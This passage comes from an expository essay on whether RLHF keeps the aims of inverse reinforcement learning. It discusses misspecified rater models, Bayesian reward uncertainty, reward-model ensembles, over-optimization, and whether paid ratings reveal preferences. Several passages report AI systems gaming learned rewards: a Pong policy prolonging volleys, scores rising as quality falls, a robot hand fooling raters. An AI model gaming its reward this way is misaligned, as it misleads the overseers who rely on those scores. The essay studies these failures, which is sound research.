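| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
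| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With four candidates, 25% is no better than guessing. The far-sighted driver merges in much the same way whatever they want, so the observer learns almost nothing. Short-sighted drivers also merge, unless they value speed so highly that they leave the road to overtake. The observer can learn what they want from this mistake, but only if the observer knows it is a mistake.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of the person can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they construct a person whose behavior is as close as you like to the assumed model in every situation, but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by more than half the largest possible squared distance.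 The construction is contrived, because it makes the person overwhelmingly likely to take exactly the actions in the data, and only those, if their true reward lies in a certain narrow range.

Hong and colleagues then rule out such cases with an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has led someone to prefer it to vanilla, making it more rewarding still must not reverse that. Write $\theta^*$ for the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for the person's actual behavior and $\tilde\pi$ for the assumed model. They prove that

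$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the assumption holds. As the model of the person gets better, the guaranteed limit on the reward error shrinks in proportion.

They tested this on gridworlds and on *Lunar Lander*, a simple video game about landing a spacecraft. For one experiment they collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before getting far enough sideways, and trained a network to imitate them. As the researchers made the assumed model less like a near-perfect player and more like this network, the inferred position of the landing pad got steadily closer to the true one. The result is reassuring, although the reward had only one unknown number and a network stood in for the "true" human.

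The two papers are compatible. Chan and colleagues found that the default model can be far enough from the truth to ruin the inference, and Hong and colleagues found that a model closer to the truth helps. But the distance in the theorem compares real and assumed behavior *under the true reward*, so nobody can measure it without already knowing what the person wants. In the flattery example, if raters are indifferent but biased, a model without the bias predicts 50% where the truth is 70%. The divergence is only 0.08, yet the inferred preference for flattery is entirely spurious. The model still appears to the developer to fit perfectly, because the learned reward has absorbed the bias.

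### Modeling what the rater believes

More recent work has tried to model one source of error at a time. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) deal with raters who misunderstand what an AI system did. In their example, from an early RLHF experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching the video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and rewarded the wrong behavior.

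Lang and Forré propose to credit the feedback to what the rater believed. They assume that people judge behavior by its features, such as "ball grasped" or "hand in front of ball", and that the total value is a weighted sum. If a vector $\epsilon(o)$ lists how strongly the rater believes each feature to be present after seeing $o$, and $R$ lists the value of each feature, then the feedback is

$$G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon(o)_\omega\, R_\omega.$$

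Suppose a rater sees the misleading video, is sure that the hand has grasped the ball, and gives a score of 1. Ordinary reward learning would assign a value of 1 to holding the hand in front of the ball, while the belief model assigns it to grasping. The belief model leaves the value of a hand in front of the ball undetermined for now, because the rater never believed they were looking at one. A second video from the side, to which the rater gives 0, would determine that value. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs across all observations cover every combination of features that can occur.

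The theory requires the developer to know the rater's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré relax this demanding requirement by showing that the developer can use different features if a linear map translates them into the rater's features in a way that fits the rater's beliefs. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might supply such features, but they haven't tested this. The main theory also assumes that feedback comes as numerical scores, and they cover comparisons only in an appendix.

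Their proposal also makes the normative assumption that people mean to reward what they think they saw. Few would dispute this for the robot hand. For flattery, the proposal helps only if the compliment misled raters, for example into believing the answer was more accurate. If they understood both answers correctly and just enjoyed the compliment, a model of their beliefs has no error to correct.

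### What RLHF gave up

RLHF abandoned less explicit modeling of human behavior than its critics suggest. Hong and colleagues describe noisy rationality as the typical assumption in reward inference, and maximum-entropy IRL makes the same assumption. Detailed models of bias existed mainly for small artificial worlds, and researchers had to specify in advance which biases to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that no amount of data would have removed that need. Language model developers gave up a 10% error term and the goal of modeling human behavior in more detail, but no working method existed for correcting raters' judgments of open-ended text.

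One advantage of collecting comparisons instead of demonstrations is that it avoids many human errors without anyone having to model them. Most of the biases that Chan and colleagues simulated are faults in planning, and someone comparing two finished answers has little planning to do, unlike someone trying to walk past a donut shop or land a spacecraft.

Fitting a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss does not avoid errors of judgment that raters share. The loss has no term for bias, so the model learns every systematic leaning in the ratings as something people want. Treating these leanings as preferences is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though the standard loss leaves it implicit. The assumption is reasonable when raters can easily see what makes an answer good, for example whether a recipe serves the right number of people. It becomes less reasonable as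 answers get harder to check, because raters then rely more on signs of quality, such as length and confidence, that a system can produce even when the answer is poor.

Anyone who makes the absorption claim has to accept this assumption along with the formula. Order consistency is a legitimate reason to use the Bradley-Terry loss, but a defender who relies on it has given up the premise that made RLHF look like IRL, that the formula describes how people's choices reflect what they want. If the defender keeps that premise, RLHF does contain a behavior model, which can be criticized on the same grounds as any other.

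## Reward uncertainty: a distribution or a single score

Even someone who knew exactly how raters choose would have to infer the reward from a limited number of choices, which many reward functions would fit about equally well. A learner can track how probable each candidate function is, or it can keep only the one that fits best, as a standard reward model does. Russell's second principle, that a machine should start out uncertain about what people want, calls for tracking the probabilities.

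### Updating a distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, respond to the ambiguity of IRL with a probability distribution over reward functions in place of a single answer. They begin with a prior $P(R)$, the probability of each reward function before anyone has watched the expert. They apply the Boltzmann rule to each of the expert's actions separately, with the action's long-run value $Q^*$ in place of its reward. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the observed actions $D$ to give the posterior:

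$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_i \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s_i, a_i; R)\big)}{\sum_a \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s_i, a; R)\big)}$$

Russell's heating system assigns a probability of one half to the occupant preferring 66 degrees and one half to their preferring 74. The room is at 70, and the occupant can turn the dial up or down. Suppose that turning it up is worth 2 more than turning it down if they prefer 74, and 2 less if they prefer 66, and let $\beta = 1$. Someone who prefers 74 then turns the dial up with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, and someone who prefers 66 does so with probability 0.12. If the occupant turns it up, the posterior probability that they prefer 74 is therefore 0.88. A second turn up in the same situation would raise it to 0.98, and a turn down instead would return it to 0.50.

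The calculation becomes hard with more than a handful of candidate reward functions, because each one needs its own round of planning. Ramachandran and Amir instead sample from the posterior, using a program that moves between neighboring reward functions and visits each roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. On random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, the average of these samples was closer to the true reward than the answer from Ng and Russell's algorithm. Exact inference is intractable even in the simplest setting, according to *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Researchers were still working on better approximations when *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposed another sampler.

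A posterior over rewards does not by itself change what a machine should do. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the best policy for the average reward. The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so averaging the values over the posterior gives the same result as averaging the rewards first. The same mathematics underlies Russell's concession about a heating system that will never learn more. The spread of the posterior matters when the machine can ask a question, when its designers care about bad outcomes as well as the average, or when somebody may correct it.

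### The same score from 4 comparisons and from 1,000

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B in 3 of 4 comparisons. The Bradley-Terry score gap that makes these judgments most probable is $\ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$. If raters prefer A in 750 of 1,000 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is still 1.10. The standard error of the gap is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$ for $n$ comparisons and a win rate of $p$, which gives 1.15 in the first case and 0.07 in the second.

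| | 3 wins in 4 | 750 wins in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting score gap | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Standard error | 1.15 | 0.07 |
| Average gap under the posterior | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| Posterior probability that B is really better | 19% | practically 0 |

The last two rows use a prior in which every win rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The posterior shows that the first verdict could easily be wrong. A learner with only the best-fitting score lacks this information, because the score is the same in both cases.

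Real reward models learn from many prompts at once rather than storing a separate score for each pair, so "4 comparisons" stands for a kind of answer that resembles little in the data. Developers also often add a regularization term that discourages extreme parameters. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, point out that minimizing a regularized loss can be interpreted as finding the most probable parameters under a posterior. The result is more cautious than the pure best fit, but it is still one set of parameters and one score per answer.

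Scores do represent another kind of uncertainty. A gap of 1.10 between two scores predicts that a quarter of judgments will favor the lower-scoring response, and a thousand more comparisons would not change that prediction. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) distinguishes this *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the judgments, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks as data accumulate. A standard reward model keeps aleatoric uncertainty, so people who say that RLHF discards uncertainty about the reward mean the epistemic kind.

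### Most IRL used point estimates too

If IRL required a full posterior over rewards, most IRL algorithms would not qualify. Ramachandran and Amir themselves show that Ng and Russell's algorithm for a fully known policy returns the single most probable reward, given a prior that expects most states to have a reward near zero. Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that several other algorithms also return only the peak of a posterior. One of these is maximum-entropy IRL, which has a uniform prior and is therefore ordinary maximum likelihood, the same method that fits a reward model.

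Choi and Kim also defend using a single reward function. In one of their examples, five states form a chain, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right, and the expert always heads right. The posterior's average reward favors the wrong action at the left end, while the reward at the posterior's peak gives the correct action in every state. This is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which is about the average over all the rewards that the posterior allows, because the example treats one of them as the true reward. The example does show that IRL researchers had technical reasons to prefer a single answer.

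A learner can also compute a posterior over rewards from comparisons, because Bayes' rule works just as well with the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2012 paper in which Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used Bayesian inference to learn from comparisons of trajectories. So a learner can keep or drop the distribution whichever kind of data it uses. The value-learning programme requires uncertainty about the reward, and only one branch of IRL ever met that requirement.

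### Choosing which question to ask

The first deep RLHF system kept some uncertainty about the reward. Christiano and colleagues usually trained three reward predictors, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. An ensemble like this stands in for a posterior, since predictors trained on slightly different data should agree where the evidence is strong and diverge where it is weak. The policy trained on the average of the three normalized scores, so the predictors' disagreement never affected its reward. The system used disagreement only to choose which pairs of clips people would compare. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and sent people those on which the predictors disagreed most.

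Christiano and colleagues called choosing pairs of clips by predictor disagreement "a crude approximation" and reported that in some tasks it led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. They would have preferred to choose pairs by how much the answer was expected to help. Disagreement is a poor guide to that when, for instance, the predictors disagree about clips that the policy will never produce again.

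Having people judge new clips throughout training did more to keep the reward accurate. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start instead, the reward predictor captured only part of the task. A policy trained on it for the video game *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which produced endless volleys. New comparisons correct errors that no measure of the predictor's own uncertainty could have flagged.

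Gleave and Irving tried choosing questions by disagreement with language models. They fine-tuned an ensemble from one pre-trained network with 417 million parameters and let it pick 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000 human judgments of summaries. Picking the pairs with the most disagreement did no better than picking at random. To find out why, they replaced the human labels with those of a model whose probabilities they knew exactly, so that they could measure the ensemble's true error on each pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that the ensemble always knew where it was weakest. They suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pre-trained network. (The test may also have understated the benefit, since the program could choose only among existing pairs and could not compose more informative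 ones.)

Cercola and colleagues got better results with a different approximation. They train one reward model as usual and then measure how sharply the loss rises as the parameters of its last layer move away from their best values. A steep rise means that the data determine a parameter precisely. This is the Laplace approximation, and the standard errors in the table above come from the same calculation with a single parameter. They use the resulting spread of scores to choose which two of a language model's answers to compare.

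With 1,400 comparisons, the reward model's accuracy was 56.1% using random pairs and 59.7% using the best setting, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 54.9% and 63.5%, from a single run. In the larger experiment, choosing the second answer purely for uncertainty gave the smallest gain of the five settings, and choosing it purely for its predicted strength gave the largest. The experiments used a small model with 70 million parameters and another reward model in place of human raters, and did not train a language model with the resulting reward model. Accuracy with random pairs was also slightly lower in the larger experiment, which suggests considerable noise.

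### What language-model developers did instead

Language model developers mostly dropped the ensemble. Gleave and Irving write that earlier work had learned "a single point-estimate" of the reward model's parameters and, to prevent high-scoring gibberish, had relied on the RLHF objective's penalty for drifting from the starting model. InstructGPT took the same approach.

Anthropic's early assistant is a partial exception. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) recount in *Helping or Herding?* that its developers trained two reward models on separate parts of the preference data. They used one to train the language model and the other to check the results. Both reward models' scores rose, but they diverged as the language model moved further from its starting point. The developers did not include this disagreement in the reward.

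*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) still describes the reward in the standard pipeline as one deterministic number. Some companies may train their current models differently, but they publish little about how they do it.

### A case where more data never helps

Zhu and colleagues prove that ignoring uncertainty can lead to poor choices no matter how many comparisons a developer collects. Their example has four options and, in effect, two features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. Option 1 has both features, option 2 only the first, option 3 neither, and option 4 only the second.

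All but one of the comparisons are between options 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. The only evidence about the first feature is therefore the single comparison between options 2 and 3. Option 3 is better, but under Bradley-Terry a rater picks option 2 with probability $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%. When that happens, maximum likelihood makes the weight on the first feature as large as the rules allow. With many comparisons, the estimates are roughly as follows.

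| Option | True reward | Estimated reward after the unlucky judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A policy that takes the highest estimate picks option 1 and loses 1.0 relative to option 4. This happens about 27% of the time, so the expected loss is about 0.27, and further comparisons between options 1 and 2 do not reduce it. Zhu and colleagues state a lower bound of 0.1 for any number of comparisons above one, although their printed proof assumes more than 500.

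Their remedy is *pessimism*. The program considers every set of weights that is plausible given the data and scores each option by the worst of them. In this example, that amounts to

$$\text{score}(a) = \hat\theta^\top \phi(a) - f\,\sqrt{\phi(a)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi(a)},$$

where $\phi(a)$ lists the option's features, $\hat\theta$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, $\Sigma$ records which differences between options appear in the data, and $f$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For option 4, the square root stays close to 1, so its deduction shrinks as comparisons accumulate. For option 2, the square root grows as $\sqrt{n}$, because only one comparison in $n$ bears on the first feature, and this cancels the shrinking of $f$. Options 1 and 2 therefore carry a large deduction forever. The program plays safe with option 3 at first and moves to option 4 once the data show that the second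 feature is good. With high probability, its loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons gave the same picture, in which the maximum-likelihood weights improved by the measure in the theorem while the policy based on them did not.

This is a worst-case result, and a Bayesian could object to it. Suppose the prior treats the first weight as equally likely to be positive or negative. After the unlucky comparison, the weight's posterior average is positive, so a policy that maximizes average reward also picks option 1. That policy fails in this world but does as well as possible on average over the worlds the prior allows. A pessimistic policy protects against the bad world but misses opportunities in others, for example when option 2 won its only comparison because it really was better.

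The data in the example are also an odd choice. A measure of uncertainty is meant to reveal the gap in them, and anyone who noticed it would ask for a second comparison between options 2 and 3. The theorem doesn't favor IRL over RLHF either, since Zhu and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for maximum-entropy IRL with pessimism added. Any method that acts on a best-fitting reward without accounting for how much evidence supports it has the same weakness.

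### The drift penalty as a substitute

The theorem assumes a policy that takes the highest estimate, but RLHF also penalizes drift from the starting model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this penalty is itself a form of pessimism, because it keeps the language model close to text that the data cover. Raters usually compare answers from models much like the starting one, so the reward model's training data probably include little evidence about answers that the starting model would almost never give. A penalty on unlikely answers therefore also penalizes answers whose scores are poorly supported.

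The match is loose, though, because the drift penalty depends only on how probable an answer was before training, not on how strong the evidence for its score is. If A and B start out equally likely and the penalty strength is 1, the ideal trained model gives A three times as often as B after 3 wins in 4, and also after 750 wins in 1,000. In the four-option example, suppose the starting model picks each option equally often. After the unlucky judgment, the model trained with the same penalty picks one of the two worst options about 80% of the time, up from 50% before training. More comparisons of options 1 and 2 don't change this. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the data often don't come from the starting model, so staying close to that model doesn't guarantee staying close to the data. They also object that developers want the model to move away from its starting point wherever they can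 be confident of an improvement.

Hahami and colleagues work out what a penalty for uncertainty would look like. If the reward of an answer is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, their pessimistic reward is

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{s^2}{2\lambda},$$

with $\lambda$ the strength of the drift penalty. They use the same constant in both places for simplicity and say that the two need not be equal. Suppose that B's score is exactly 0 and A's is 1.10, with the standard errors in the earlier table, and let $\lambda = 1$. A's pessimistic score is then 0.43 after 4 comparisons and still 1.10 after 1,000. The ideal trained model gives A about 1.5 times as often as B in the first case and three times as often in the second.

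They also derive the opposite formula, $\mu + s^2/2\lambda$, from a Bayesian argument in which uncertainty raises the reward. In that argument, $e^{r/\lambda}$ is the probability that an answer is optimal, and averaging this exponential favors answers that might turn out to be excellent. Averaging the ordinary RLHF objective over the posterior would give $\mu$, because that objective is linear in the reward. So the posterior doesn't determine whether uncertainty should raise a score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Developers who lower uncertain scores do so because optimization favors answers that the reward model overrates.

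Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the two safeguards directly. They measured *over-optimization*, in which the learned score keeps rising after real quality has started to fall. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters and labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In the more realistic version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels. They then trained much smaller reward models on these labels, optimized a language model against them, and used the large reward model to check whether the language model's answers had actually improved.

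With a single reward model and flipped labels, a drift penalty eliminated over-optimization only at a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced the final model's quality. A cautious ensemble of five reward models needed a weight of only 0.01, with no notable loss of quality. Without the penalty, the ensemble reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. The penalty therefore works best alongside some measure of the reward model's uncertainty.

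### How well ensembles work

Coste and colleagues trained an ensemble of five reward models on the same data and from the same pre-trained network, varying only the random starting point of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest of the five, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

The simplest test generated up to 12,500 answers to a prompt and kept the one with the best score. All three ensembles improved the true quality of the chosen answer over the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 70 to 75% with flipped labels. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimization in either case, but the plain mean over-optimized with flipped labels, because one member that badly overrates an answer can pull the mean up.

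These results seem to conflict with those of Gleave and Irving, who found that disagreement within a similar ensemble barely tracked its errors. But the two papers use ensembles for different purposes. Gleave and Irving wanted to choose good questions, which requires ranking thousands of ordinary pairs by how much there is to learn from each. Coste and colleagues wanted to guard against over-optimization, which only requires some disagreement about the extreme answers an optimizer finds, where a single model's errors are largest. They also dealt with an easier kind of error, since random label flips push different reward models in different directions.

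Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to examine more closely what the members of an ensemble have in common. They pre-trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, which differed only in their random seeds. These models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. At the largest size, accuracy on a dialogue task averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models from different pre-training runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Their rankings of the language model's answers diverged further during RLHF, especially when the drift penalty was weak.

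Ensembles whose members came from different pre-training runs worked better than ensembles whose members shared one, and both beat single reward models. This supports Gleave and Irving's guess about why their ensemble failed. But the better kind of ensemble is very expensive, since few organizations can afford to pre-train a large model five times.

Much of the later work has tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches three separate scoring layers to one shared network, which did about as well in its test as three complete reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles built from LoRA adapters (small trainable add-ons) protected better than separate scoring layers. All these designs share one pre-trained network, so they lack the variety that comes from pre-training each member separately,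 which Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful.

Even the ensembles that took more compute missed some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused stock answer formats. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so a cautious rule based on disagreement could not correct them.

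Even a perfect posterior over rewards would have the same problem if it assumed the wrong model of the raters. In the earlier example, where a flattering answer wins 70% of the time, a Bayesian reward model would put nearly all its probability on people wanting flattery after 1,000 comparisons, unless it also gave some probability to a model of rater behavior with a bias term. None of the ensembles or Bayesian reward models in these experiments does that. They measure how much the reward might change with more data of the same kind, so they can't detect an error that recurs throughout the data.

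Value-learning researchers also wanted uncertainty about the reward to give a deployed machine a reason to defer to people. In an assistance game, for example, the machine treats a correction as evidence about what people want. A conservative reward model, however, only lowers some scores during training, and the finished language model has no explicit distribution over rewards that a user's correction could update.

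## What counts as evidence: conduct or paid judgments

Russell's third principle is that a machine's evidence about human preferences should ultimately come from human behavior. RLHF gets most of its evidence from people a company pays to say which of two answers is better. Proponents of the abandonment claim count this as a loss, because a contractor comparing answers doesn't show what she wants the way a driver on the road does. The usual reply is that picking an answer is also behavior.

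### Revealed preference, from Samuelson to IRL

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, so that economists would not need to refer to mental states. If a shopper buys apples when she could have afforded oranges, she has *revealed* a preference for apples. The idea has some content because it rules out certain behavior, such as buying the oranges on another day when she could again afford either.

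Economists still infer preferences from choices, but most no longer define preferences that way. Most now treat a preference as a ranking in someone's mind and choices as evidence of it. The difference matters when people make mistakes. If a shopper picks up decaf by accident, she prefers decaf under Samuelson's definition, but on the modern view her choice is misleading evidence of what she prefers.

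Choices are often good evidence because they have consequences for the person choosing. The shopper pays for the apples and then eats them, so she has a reason to choose carefully. If she says in a survey that she likes apples, which economists call a *stated preference*, she loses nothing by being wrong, and she may say it because apples sound healthy.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) connects IRL to this tradition. In IRL, a reward function takes the place of the economist's utility function. The Pittsburgh taxi drivers whose routes Ziebart and colleagues studied fit the tradition well, since a bad route wasted their working time. But IRL data have never come only from conduct with real stakes. The ten people who played *Lunar Lander* for Hong and colleagues lost nothing when they crashed, and anyone who demonstrates a task because a researcher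 asked is partly performing for the researcher.

### What a rater does

Some companies ask raters not only which of two answers is better but also by how much. In his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert gives the example of an eight-point scale, with no option for a tie, that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. Almost every developer then reduces the result to a winner and a loser. Companies buy these labels in batches, and a typical contract costs around $500,000. Buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions for the raters, which outsiders usually don't see. OpenAI did publish the instructions for InstructGPT, which contain pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are.

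One argument holds that a paid rater's label is not a revealed preference, because a choice reveals what someone wants only if they expect to live with the result. Raters don't live with the result, since a contractor who prefers one recipe to another will cook neither. They are also answering somebody else's question, often under written rules about what "better" means, and their pay and further work depend on following those rules. The label therefore records how the rater applied the rules, or the rater's opinion where the rules are vague.

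The premise about consequences is too strong. Someone can prefer autumn to spring without having to choose between them, and will usually say so truthfully. A rater with nothing at stake may still have a real preference, but has less reason to report it carefully. The premise that raters don't live with the result is true of contractors but not of users who rate answers to their own questions.

Companies differ in how far written rules decide the label. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgments to new cases, providing independent evidence about some fact or about a community's views, and exercising authority as representatives of the public. He puts InstructGPT under extension. Its researchers screened contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75%, and settled edge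 cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the contractors'. For its early assistant, Anthropic instead let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne classifies as evidence. InstructGPT's labels are therefore closer to applications of a policy, while Anthropic's are closer to the raters' stated opinions.

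### Whose reward explains the click?

Choosing a label is certainly behavior. The rater picks one of two options, which is all that Jeon and colleagues' formalism of choice sets requires, and has a stake in the choice because raters want to be paid. But if we treat the labels as conduct that reveals what a contractor wants, the reward that best explains them is finishing the batch and passing the quality checks. Similarly, a referee's decision to award a penalty has consequences for her career, but we don't conclude from it that she wants the team to score.

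Suppose a user asks whether a mole on their arm is dangerous. Answer A is short and reassuring, while answer B lists the warning signs and recommends seeing a doctor. The rater picks B, and there are at least four possible explanations for that choice.

| Whose reward | Why the rater picked B | What would change the pick |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's, as a worker | B is more likely to pass the quality checks | Different checks or pay |
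| The rater's, as a reader | The rater likes thorough answers | A rater with other tastes |
| The user's | The rater thinks B will help this user more | News that a doctor has already examined the mole |
| The guideline author's | The rules favor caution on medical questions | New rules |

The click and the reward model's training example are the same in every row. A company could tell the accounts apart, for instance, by rewriting the rules for half of its raters and seeing whether their labels change.

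InstructGPT's developers trained reward models on the preferences of some groups of contractors and tested them on a group left out of training. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences among the contractors they had learned from and 69.6% among the others. If private taste explained most choices, the second figure should have been much lower. The models had evidently learned something the contractors shared, which could be the guidelines, a common idea of what users need, or similar tastes in a group that had all passed the same screening.

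*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. The raters themselves may not know which they are following. Coyne points out that contractors told to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" could reasonably apply company policy, their own understanding of these words or their community's. If raters apply different standards, the reward model learns a mixture that represents nobody in particular.

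Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise the further possibility that no reward explains a rater's click. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. When asked the same political question months later, many respondents gave an essentially unrelated answer. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar inconsistency in two public datasets of human ratings. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The verdict can therefore depend on inconsistent raters, though a reversal doesn't prove that the original majority was wrong, since removing raters also changes whose views are in the data.

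Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons reflect stable preferences, especially those between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one. One of their signs of a genuine preference is that it predicts what the person chooses, so they check stated opinions against conduct.

### Judging by a standard

Labels are better defended as judgments than as conduct. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe them as judgments of *goodness-of-a-kind*, or how good something is as a thing of its type. Someone who hates horror films can still tell which of two is scarier. In the same way, a rater can judge which answer follows the user's instructions better without wanting either. On this view, the labels are data about standards such as harmlessness, and RLHF does not recover any person's reward function, even though its developers often describe it as learning human preferences.

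If that is right, having nothing at stake is no more a defect in a rater than in a referee. RLHF can still infer a hidden score from noisy choices, so the absorption claim holds as a claim about inference. But the score describes a standard that somebody set, so calling it "what people want" requires a further argument that the standard serves the system's users.

Lambert and colleagues think that such arguments are often missing because RLHF combines tools from fields that used similar words for different things. RL took its optimization methods from control engineering, where an objective such as using less energy has a fixed, measurable meaning. RLHF applies these methods to a learned preference score, which assumes that preferences can be measured and that raising the score improves behavior. In practice, developers also assume that pairwise comparisons are an adequate basis for human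 values, that one model can represent many people, and that shifts in preferences over time and across contexts do little harm.

They also cite the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between choice, which answers "what do I want?", and preference, which answers "is X better than Y?". A rater answers the second question directly, but the verdict may not match what any user would choose. An IRL researcher observes choices and has to infer preferences from them, even though people may choose something other than what they think is better.

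### Corrections, off switches and clean carpets

Value-learning researchers hoped to use much more than demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues argue that people constantly reveal what they want while doing something else. Someone who pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop has chosen that push over all the others they could have made. The robot can infer the smoothly altered path that the push implies, and learn to keep away from laptops both now and later.

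Switching a robot off seems to carry much less information, but the same recipe works. Suppose a cleaning robot is rolling towards a vase while its owner watches. She can press the off button or do nothing. If she does nothing, the robot follows its planned trajectory, $\xi_R$. If she presses the button, it stops where it is and stays there, which gives a different trajectory, $\xi_{\text{off}}$. With these two options in the choice set, the Boltzmann model gives

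$$P(\text{off} \mid r) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(\xi_{\text{off}}) - r(\xi_R)]\big).$$

Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to her caring about the vase and to her caring only about a clean floor. If she cares about the vase, stopping is worth 3 more to her than carrying on. If she cares only about the floor, stopping is worth 1 less. She then presses the button with probability 0.95 if she cares about the vase and 0.27 if she doesn't. When she presses it, the robot's probability that she cares about the vase rises from 50% to 78%. If she lets the robot carry on, it falls to 6%.

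That last inference is safe only if she was watching. If she was in the next room, pressing the button was not a real option, and the robot will wrongly conclude that the vase doesn't matter. Jeon and colleagues would also consider what else she could have done. If she could have nudged the robot aside or told it to go around, but pressed the button instead, she implied that stopping was more appropriate.

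The Bradley-Terry formula applies again, with the owner pressing the robot's off button instead of a rater choosing between two answers. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the owner, unlike the rater, has to live with the consequences, such as cleaning up a broken vase.

People can even leave evidence behind before the robot arrives. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. The carpet is pristine, so people must have avoided walking on it, and the robot should too. Here the choice set is all the states the room could have been in, and each state maps to the histories that would have produced it. (The carpet might also be new, which would change the conclusion.)

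Much of this was an ambition rather than a working technology. Jeon and colleagues illustrate these kinds of evidence in a small grid world with three features, and they note that earlier work had not spelled out how to learn a reward from shutdown. They also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. By relying on paid comparisons, RLHF developers passed over a research agenda that was promising but not yet proven as a source of data about what people want from a chatbot.

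### When conduct misleads

People can also spend money or effort on things that, on reflection, they don't want. The smoker in Evans and colleagues' example buys every packet himself but wishes he didn't smoke. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain habit as a way to avoid the effort of planning, so a commuter who absent-mindedly drives towards her old office reveals nothing about where she wants to go. They also discuss preferences that adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Someone who has never had the chance to study may stop wanting to, and a machine that learned from her conduct would help to keep her in that situation.

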